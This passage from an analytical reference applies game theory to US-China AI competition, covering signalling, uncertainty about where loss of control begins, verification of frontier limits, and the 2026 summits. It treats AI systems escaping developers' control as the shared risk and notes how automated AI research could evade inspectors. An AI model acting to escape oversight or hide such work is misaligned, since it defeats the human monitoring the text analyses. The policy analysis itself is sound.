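But B has good reason to distrust A's warnings. Suppose A privately puts the loss at 30 and plans to race. If it can frighten B into holding back, it gets 2 instead of −7.7. A can also gain by pretending to be frightened itself, just as it can by falsely promising restraint. A rival government's alarm is therefore weak evidence of either the danger or the rival's intentions. A test that B's scientists can repeat on B's own models is much more convincing, but publishing it may reveal how A trains or monitors its systems.

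Feigned confidence never helps A with these numbers. B races anyway if it puts the loss at 30 and holds back anyway if it puts the loss at 120. If it puts the loss at 70, A's apparent confidence would provoke it into racing. Pretending to be unafraid helps only against a rival that would give way if it expected A to race, as in the game of chicken.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Loss of control may begin only above some threshold of capability, with systems below it being safe. Governments can then be unsure how bad a catastrophe would be or where the threshold lies, and these two kinds of uncertainty have very different effects.

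Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, compared them in an experiment with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, who weren't told that the game represented climate change. The students played in groups of ten. Each could contribute up to ten chips costing 10 cents each and up to ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each member of the group 5 cents, but if the group contributed too few, each member lost €15. Before contributing, each student proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution, neither of which was binding.

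Suppose the group needs exactly 150 chips and everyone else contributes 15. A student who withholds one expensive chip saves 95 cents, after subtracting the lost 5 cents, but causes the catastrophe and loses €15. As in a stag hunt, each student therefore does best by contributing if the others do and by contributing nothing if they don't.

Now suppose the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. Within that range, an expensive chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 1 percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the student who buys it, so the student does better to keep the 95 cents. But the chip is worth €2 to the group, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

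| Threshold (chips) | Loss per student | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Average contribution (chips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Uncertainty about the threshold ruined cooperation, but uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce it. In each of the two failures with a known threshold, one student contributed far less than they had pledged. When the threshold was unknown, students proposed higher targets, averaging about 166 chips, but contributed less than half of that, and most broke their pledges.

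In a second paper, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg asked how much uncertainty about the threshold it takes for cooperation to collapse. If the possible thresholds span W chips, contributing one more chip lowers the expected loss by €15/W. This exceeds the net cost of 95 cents only if W is below 15.8. Cooperation should therefore be stable when the range is 10 chips wide and collapse when it is 20 wide.

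| Possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Students who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The prediction held. With a range of 145 to 155, the six groups that weren't certain to escape still had at least a 30 per cent chance. With a range of 140 to 160, catastrophe struck every group. (The first and last rows match the 2012 results exactly, so they probably come from the same groups.)

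Students in these experiments made only one decision, while governments can watch each other and learn more about the danger as they go. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people play in groups of six for ten rounds. A group that contributed less than a threshold amount lost 90 per cent of its remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. Others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and some of these received a narrower range halfway through.

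Of the groups that knew the threshold, 90 per cent contributed at least $120, compared with 30 per cent of those that received no warning. The figure was only 40 per cent among groups whose warning narrowed the range to $84 to $156, and 70 per cent among those whose warning narrowed it to $108 to $132. With ten groups in each condition, the difference between the narrower warning and no warning isn't statistically significant. Only 20 per cent of the groups with the narrower warning contributed the $132 that would have made them completely safe.

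### Whether AI has a known threshold

AI is much closer to the uncertain case. Nobody knows how capable a system must be to escape its developers' control, and that threshold presumably rises as safety research improves. Measurements of AI's capabilities are also imprecise, as Rendall and colleagues note, so even a government that knew the threshold might not know how close its own systems were to it.

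The effect on the payoff table can be large. Suppose both governments knew that the next generation of AI would escape control. Even with L at 30, racing alone would then be worth −25, both racing −32 and holding back alone −40. The game would be a stag hunt in which each state needed only 24 per cent confidence that the other would hold back. If they instead thought each project had a 10 per cent chance of crossing the threshold, the same L would give a prisoner's dilemma.

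Knowing where the danger begins would not stop two governments from racing while they were still well short of it. If both knew that the next generation of AI was safe, each would have a strong reason to build it first, and they would race until they reached the last safe generation.

The experiments also allow a more hopeful reading, because the dividing line of 15.8 chips depends on the size of the loss. If each student had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the line would have been at 158 chips, and cooperation would have been an equilibrium even if the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200. Governments that consider loss of control vastly worse than what they would give up through restraint might therefore be able to cooperate despite great uncertainty. The experiments don't test this, because no student could lose more than €20 in the catastrophe.

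They also leave out two important features of the AI rivalry. All members of a group had the same information about the danger, so nobody had to deal with a sceptic, and no student gained power over the others by contributing less. Cooperation would be harder with a sceptical or ambitious rival, but probably easier with two players instead of ten.

Where nature provides no clear threshold, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend that treaties include a deterrent. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, did so by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. States could likewise agree on a limit for AI training and penalties for exceeding it. A definite limit would help them coordinate, but the penalties would have to outweigh what a state hoped to gain by exceeding it.

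### Information about a rival's progress

Governments may agree about the danger and still not know how advanced their rival is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models how this affects safety. Two states compete to build a dangerous technology. Each has a level of research capability and chooses how much of it to give up for safety. The winner then uses the technology, and the less capability it gave up, the more likely a disaster that harms both. For each state, winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a safe victory by the rival is worth 1 − η, where η measures enmity.

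They compare three situations. In the first, states know neither their own capability nor their rival's. In the second, each knows only its own, and in the third, both levels are public. *Decisiveness* here means how reliably a small lead in performance wins the race, not how much power victory brings. This is narrower than its meaning elsewhere in this reference.

Making capabilities public reduces competition between states that find they are far apart, because the laggard has little hope and the leader has room to be careful. But states that find they are close cut safety drastically. Suppose enmity is 0.9 and the better performer always wins. A leader ahead by 0.9 can be completely safe. If its lead is 0.45, it can maintain only half of full safety, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With a lead of 0.09, the chance is 90 per cent.

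On balance, public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. A race in which states don't even know their own capability is the safest of the three, or at least as safe as one with private information, because neither state can tell whether cutting corners would help it win.

Risk also rises when the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's. With enmity at 0.9 and no information about capabilities, states put up to 45 per cent less into safety when both sides' precautions count equally than when only the winner's count. Each state bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit with its rival.

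Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with cold war cases. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", apparently hoping that the United States would give up an unwinnable contest. The American government could not check the size of the lead and built missiles faster. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The Sputnik satellite launch, by contrast, was a public demonstration between close rivals, and it also set off a race.

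These cases illustrate the problem but don't test it, since nobody measured how much safety either side gave up. Still, the missile bluff suggests that if the American or Chinese government exaggerates its progress in AI, it may frighten its rival into working harder.

Poor information also affects when states stop. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models competing firms, where a firm facing a high risk of disaster would stop if and only if its rivals did. If the firms can't observe one another well, they enter a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that another will give up first.

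### Whether faster development would bring clarity

In a RAND collection written with colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is the long period before AGI, when states know that something transformative is coming but can't judge each other's abilities or intentions. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her view, faster and more open development would shorten this period. AGI might then help governments predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions, and avoid wars that neither side wants.

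Kreps assumes that governments can see some signs of each other's progress, such as test results and computing power in use. She concedes that openness is itself a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides may lose its advantage. She also assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away. If it is much closer, less of the period of ambiguity remains to be shortened.

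Her argument is strongest where the main danger is war by miscalculation. If each year of ambiguity carries a 1 per cent risk of such a war, cutting the period from 20 years to 10 lowers the total risk from about 18 to 10 per cent. Assuming loss of control would be as bad as the war, the faster course is worthwhile only if it raises the risk of losing control by less than about 9 percentage points.

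Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed would raise that risk. He observes that AI companies once held back new models for months, but now often give outside testers only days or weeks. Competition therefore leaves less time to find out how dangerous a system is, even as the system's existence makes its developer's progress clearer.

Kreps's proposal would mainly resolve states' uncertainty about their rivals. It would do less to show where loss of control begins, unless states found out by crossing that line. And if the race is close and highly decisive, the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues implies that even a clearer view of rivals would make the race more dangerous. If states were more open without moving faster, they would keep much of the benefit she hopes for and could use the time this left for safety research.

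### What Washington and Beijing say

American leaders speak mostly about losing to China. The Trump administration called its July 2025 plan for AI *Winning the Race*. Rendall and colleagues report that President Trump, who says that whoever wins AI wins, insisted in September 2026 that the United States was ahead and would stay ahead. Before a White House summit on 24 September, he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times took to mean that he still opposed guardrails (*'Under human control'*, 2026).

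At the same summit, the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, said that both countries were responsible for keeping AI "always under human control". The contrast reappeared in Shenzhen in November, judging by the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But Trump has talked about more than winning. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes his remark that the technology "may be too super" and his agreement with Xi on some "joint guardrails".

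The most explicit Chinese warning appeared that same month in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan added that in an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and might even threaten human survival.

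That warning is a small part of a long essay that also discusses deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and poor countries' lack of access to AI. The essay blames unnamed countries' export controls for destroying trust between the major powers. As jacquesthibs notes, it doesn't call for slower development, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. A follow-up on the journal's website, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (求是网, 2026), calls for keeping AI under human control but also for giving industry room to innovate.

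In *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*, an interview with Zhang (张, 2026), Nicolas Miailhe of AI Safety Connect, which promotes international talks on AI safety, said that an official Chinese governance framework published in September 2026 also names loss of control as a risk. This doesn't show how much the Chinese government would give up to avoid that risk.

Either a country's fears or its position in the race could explain these statements. A trailing state gains if the leading state slows down, so China would have reason to call for restraint even if its government thought loss of control very unlikely. The leading state has reason to resist limits even if it is privately worried. Suppose a government that feared loss of control would call for human control of AI 90 per cent of the time, and one that only wanted to slow its rival would do so 70 per cent of the time. An observer who began with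 even odds and then heard such a call should be only 56 per cent confident that the fear was real.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is determined to build superintelligence, but an American congressional commission took the contest seriously enough in 2024 to recommend a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Part of the dispute is about what counts as racing. China can compete hard to build and sell good AI without trying to build a system that would dominate the world.

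The conduct of Chinese companies supports both readings. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist treats self-improving AI as a plain idea. To jacquesthibs, Chinese companies seem to have begun taking AGI seriously, but not superintelligence. A company could still start a process of self-improvement without intending to build superintelligence.

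In *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, the Chinese commentator Zhou (周, 2026) says the gap with the United States is narrowing and notes that three leading Chinese companies released the full weights of their models in 2026 for others to download and run. A state seeking a secret, decisive lead would be unlikely to allow this for its best systems. But releasing models is also a sensible way for a follower to win customers and developers, and China could end the practice if it took the lead.

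### What spending and chip controls reveal

A state's actions are often better evidence of its beliefs than its words, because actions take more resources. Zhou cites Stargate, a $500 billion American programme of data centres, as an effort to consolidate the country's advantage. Spending on this scale shows that investors and officials expect a lot from AI, but not whether they see the rivalry as a contest for relative gains or as a risk of shared catastrophe. Companies would build data centres anyway to serve paying customers.

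Chip controls are just as hard to interpret. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the United States tightened its limits on exports of AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, found large disagreements over chips despite the friendly words. A government might impose such controls because it wants to dominate China, because it fears Chinese dominance, or because it mainly fears losing control of AI and wants either fewer dangerous projects or a lead large enough to slow down safely. China is likely to infer a hostile motive because the controls weaken it in every case.

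A concession that sets back the state making it, of the kind Kydd describes, would reveal more. On the standard numbers, a leading state would have to put the loss from catastrophe above about 89 before it would slow its best laboratory while its rival kept racing. A state that put the loss at 70 would keep racing until it trusted its rival, so it would act the same way as a state that doubted the danger.

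## Separating military and economic competition from shared frontier risks

Disputes over chips and weapons make each government doubt the other's motives, but the governments may not have to settle them before reaching an agreement on loss of control. Under one proposal, the United States and China would compete freely over chips, commercial products and ordinary military AI, such as drones and logistics software. They would cooperate only on frontier work that could lead to a loss of control, above all any attempt to build superintelligence.

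Katzke and Futerman come close to this position. They point out that the main American aim is to keep a general technological lead over China, which a state can pursue without racing to superintelligence. They would leave narrow military systems, such as autonomous drones, to separate agreements.

In the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du propose that the two countries cooperate only to contain AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through shared software and third countries. The United States would not need to trust China, share its best models or slow down. This cooperation could limit the damage from a race but wouldn't stop one.

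### One game into two

With the standard numbers and L at 30, the whole rivalry is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose ordinary competition accounts for 60 per cent of the gain from dominating, the loss from being dominated and the cost of an arms race, while frontier work accounts for the other 40 per cent and all the risk of catastrophe.

| | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rivalry | 2 | 0 | −7.7 | −13 | Prisoner's dilemma |
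| Ordinary competition | 3 | 0 | −1.2 | −6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Frontier work | −1 | 0 | −6.5 | −7 | Stag hunt |

The payoffs in the last two rows add up to those in the first. A state that must race everywhere or nowhere will race everywhere. If it can choose separately in each area, it still competes over chips and products but holds back at the frontier when it is at least 33 per cent confident that its rival will too. If both hold back at the frontier, each gets −1.2 instead of −7.7.

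The result depends on how much of the prize comes from frontier work. If the share is above 60 per cent, frontier work is a prisoner's dilemma and the split achieves nothing. If it is below about 34 per cent, holding back at the frontier is the dominant strategy. Anyone who thinks superintelligence would decide the whole contest, as Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument, puts almost the entire prize at the frontier, so their case for restraint has to rest on the size of the danger. The split can still help if the danger is large. With L at 70, the whole rivalry is already a stag hunt, and moving 10 per cent of the prize into ordinary competition lowers the required confidence from 46 to 26 per cent.

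These figures depend on three assumptions that are open to doubt: that governments can tell the two kinds of work apart, that holding back at the frontier doesn't weaken a state elsewhere, and that inspectors learn little except whether a state is complying.

### Telling frontier work from the rest

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined attempts to limit 24 military technologies that also have civilian uses. They asked how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use each technology. Wide use matters because inspectors checking one thing will see many others.

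| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: best prospects | Warships and aircraft: agreements with little or restricted inspection |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear fuel production: intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, modern satellites: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right cell the "dead zone". The only agreement they found there, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems. They expect AI to fall there too.

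A technology's military and civilian uses can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites, so the Americans stopped asking for inspections. Satellites became harder to tell apart because a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

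Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. They put a superintelligence project in the top left cell because it would need the largest data centres and because no economy can depend on a system that doesn't exist yet.

Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism about AI is inconclusive because it extends their theory beyond the cases they tested. They excluded technologies that only improve other weapons, as electricity does, and AI is largely a technology of this kind. They also ask whether outsiders can tell military work from civilian work. This is the wrong distinction for loss of control, because a company's commercial model could escape as easily as a defence ministry's. Inspectors would need to know how capable a system was likely to be, whoever intended to use it. The size of a training run gives some indication of capability and is easier to observe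 than the system's purpose.

Size could become a poor guide, however. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or if better algorithms let them use much smaller runs. Automated AI research would also be hard to detect, because thousands of copies of an existing model could design its successor in ordinary data centres, and from outside this would look much like serving customers.

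Governments could try to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI where the technology itself doesn't. In their 2025 chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would put verifiable watermarks in military AI, or run it on separate hardware and isolated networks. Companies might join to keep government customers. The American chemical industry took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention when exclusion would have cost it up to $600 million a year. The cartel would make ordinary military competition easier to observe, but a watermark on a drone's software wouldn't help anyone find a dangerous commercial project.

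### Holding back without losing the rest

The same chips, data centres and models serve business, the armed forces and frontier research. Anthropic sells its Claude model commercially, and by November 2024, according to Vaynman and Volpe's chapter, it had also put Claude into a Top Secret environment to help the American nuclear security agency evaluate risks.

Automated AI research is the hardest case. An AI agent that can write software, run experiments and interpret the results is valuable to almost any company, and it is also most of what a laboratory needs to automate the design of better AI. Many companies already depend on the tools that could produce superintelligence, although Katzke and Futerman are right that no economy depends on superintelligence itself. If a state banned its laboratories from using such agents for AI research, its commercial models would probably fall behind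 too.

Separating the two contests can fail if racing at the frontier also brings even a small advantage in ordinary competition. In the example above, racing alone at the frontier is worth −1. If it also brings an ordinary competitive advantage worth more than 1, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. That threshold is a third of the value of dominating ordinary competition. An advantage worth only 0.5 that lowers the rival's payoff by 1 raises the confidence a state needs in its rival's restraint from 33 to 75 per cent.

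Ordinary competition can also make an agreement on the frontier harder to enforce. Suppose inspectors have a 10 per cent chance each week of noticing a secret training run. They will catch a run that lasts 16 weeks about 81 per cent of the time. If unrestricted competition lets the cheater acquire four times as many chips and finish the run in 4 weeks, they will catch it only about 34 per cent of the time. An agreement that does not limit chips therefore needs faster detection every year.

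### What inspectors would learn

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines why states seldom agree to limit weapons, even though two states that expect to spend heavily on them would both be better off with an agreement that preserved the same balance at less expense. A state can prove that it is complying by giving inspectors enough access, so fear of cheating can't fully explain why such agreements are rare. But the same access may reveal where the state's bases are weak or how to attack them.

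In one model of arms control, one state could arm in secret and the other monitors it. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If no level of monitoring does both, the states can't reach an agreement.

How quickly cheating can succeed largely determines how much monitoring is necessary. Suppose a secret project has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period. Success is worth 20 more to the cheater than being punished, each attempt reduces the cheater's payoff by 1, and a state receives a reward worth 5 for complying, which it loses if it is caught cheating. If payoffs now and in the next period count equally, the condition in Coe and Vaynman's model implies that inspectors must have at least an 11 per cent chance of detecting an attempt. If the project's chance of success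 doubles to 20 per cent, they need at least a 50 per cent chance.

Coe and Vaynman also find that if inspections revealed nothing except whether a state was cheating, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the other side would learn of the cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without an agreement, so signing would leave it no worse off. This weakens the argument that states can't limit a decisive technology because the reward for cheating is too great. But the result requires monitoring that exposes no other secrets, and few real inspections come close to that.

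The historical cases they examine show how much the other secrets matter. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other governments were therefore never reassured, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, the great powers made the most progress on limiting large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards. Britain resisted inspections of its other forces for fear of exposing their weaknesses.

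A superintelligence project might be easier to inspect than an army. Satellites can detect a giant data centre under construction without anyone entering it. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping the computers that train frontier models away from those that run military AI, so that inspectors at one learn little about the other. The history of nuclear inspections offers some support for this idea. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal commercial nuclear technology, but they didn't mention any danger to their armed forces, and West Germany accepted inspections.

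The comparison with nuclear inspections fails if inspectors have to look inside the models. A nuclear inspector can measure uranium without learning how to build a better power station. Vaynman and Volpe argue that checks on general-purpose models would probably require access to algorithms, training data and deployment plans, which laboratories most want to hide. How much inspectors would need to see depends on the limit they are checking. Checking a cap on computing power would reveal relatively little, but the cap might miss a dangerous system trained with an efficient new method. A ban on AI that improves itself would address the danger more directly, but inspectors would have to read the research to enforce it.

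Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer for a country with a free press and civilian-owned sites, because outsiders already know much of what inspectors might discover. That describes the United States better than China, although the US government's secret work with AI companies narrows the difference.

Where monitoring is impossible, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states agree on how to behave rather than what to possess. They admit that a state could then respond only after the damage was done. Responding late may be tolerable for a cyberattack on a bank, but it is a poor safeguard against an AI system that nobody can recover control of.

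Their cartel also works only if states gain little by cheating. Any secret lead must be short, and the first state to reach AGI must be unable to eliminate its adversaries. Katzke and Futerman assume that the first state to reach superintelligence could eliminate them. If they are right, only very good monitoring could make an agreement safe, and the largest data centres are the most promising place to try it.

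### The talks of 2026

The United States and China held talks on AI in September 2026, while continuing to compete over it. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York that month. China's commerce ministry described the talks as the two countries' first dialogue on AI, although their officials had discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. On the day of the White House summit, President Trump wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice.

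The summit produced two agreements (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The governments established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. They also agreed to open a channel for communicating about incidents, but the White House didn't say what would count as one. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

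The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance reported that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" but gave no details. The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him insisting that this had "nothing to do with competition". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

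The United States had tightened its chip limits three days before the Shenzhen meeting. AsiaOne reports that the limits extended to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

| Measure | Status | Effect on frontier development |
|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Dialogue | Agreed in September | None so far |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September, "incident" undefined | None, though it could limit damage |
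| Guardrails | Reported in November, without details | Unknown |
| Humans involved in major military operations | Announced by Bessent in November | None |
| Tighter chip controls | Imposed by the United States alone | Slows Chinese frontier and commercial work alike |

Competition and cooperation stayed separate in one sense. The United States tightened its chip controls, but China still took part in the summit and discussed AI there. This modestly supports Bessent's view that rivals can agree on some matters while competing on others.

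It is a weak test of the proposal, though, because neither government has agreed to anything that would slow its frontier work. The commitment on military decisions covers ordinary military AI, which the proposal would leave to competition. It could prevent a war started by a machine's mistake, but requiring a human to approve every missile launch would not stop a model from escaping a laboratory.

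There were also signs that governments were mixing the two subjects. Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's main requests at the September summit. At the United Nations that week, Pakistan, a founding member of China's new AI cooperation organisation, warned that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology. Bessent himself told CNBC that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. If keeping a lead counts as a safety measure, American officials can justify almost any competitive policy as protection against a shared risk, and China has reason to suspect that any American safety proposal is meant to preserve that lead.

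Sarah Kreps told ABC News, in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because both have stressed AI's value for global competition. This is consistent with what the governments agreed on first.

### Which measures cost a state its position

One way to sort the possible measures is by how far a state would fall behind if it complied and its rival didn't. The ratings below are judgements, since nobody has measured these effects.

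| Measure | What a state loses if only it complies | Effect on the risk of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on using AI to make biological weapons | Almost nothing | None directly |
| Reporting serious incidents | A little, if reports expose weaknesses | May limit the damage |
| Sharing methods for controlling AI | A little, if they help the rival go faster | Lowers it |
| Human approval of major military operations | Some speed in battle | None directly |
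| Separate hardware for military AI | Some secrecy and flexibility | None directly |
| Cap on the largest training runs | Possibly its lead | Lowers it |
| Limits on automated AI research | Possibly its lead, and commercial sales | Could lower it most, if inspectors can check |

Even reporting incidents is a small prisoner's dilemma. Zhang and Du observe that disclosure makes everyone safer, but disclosing a failure puts the discloser at a disadvantage and may show attackers where to strike. But the stakes are low enough that each government could learn from a few exchanges whether the other was reporting honestly.

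Sharing control methods offers more, because it can help even if both states keep racing. If shared methods halved each project's risk to 5 per cent, each state's payoff from a joint race with L at 30 would rise from −7.7 to about −4.9. But with L at 70, the same improvement would raise the payoff for racing alone from −2 to 1.5, turning the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. The improvement would help two states already in a race, but it might lead two that had been holding back to start one.

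In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a sequence of steps to the UN Security Council. Governments would begin with a measure every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and finally create a global alert system. The early steps would provide little evidence of how a state would act when restraint required a large sacrifice. But states could still use them to train inspectors and test equipment that a later limit on frontier training would require.

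Such a limit would have to deal with the existing American lead. A cap that let China catch up would end an advantage the United States wants to keep, while a freeze would make that advantage permanent. China might accept a freeze in return for looser chip controls, but the governments would then be bargaining over the competition the proposal is supposed to leave alone.
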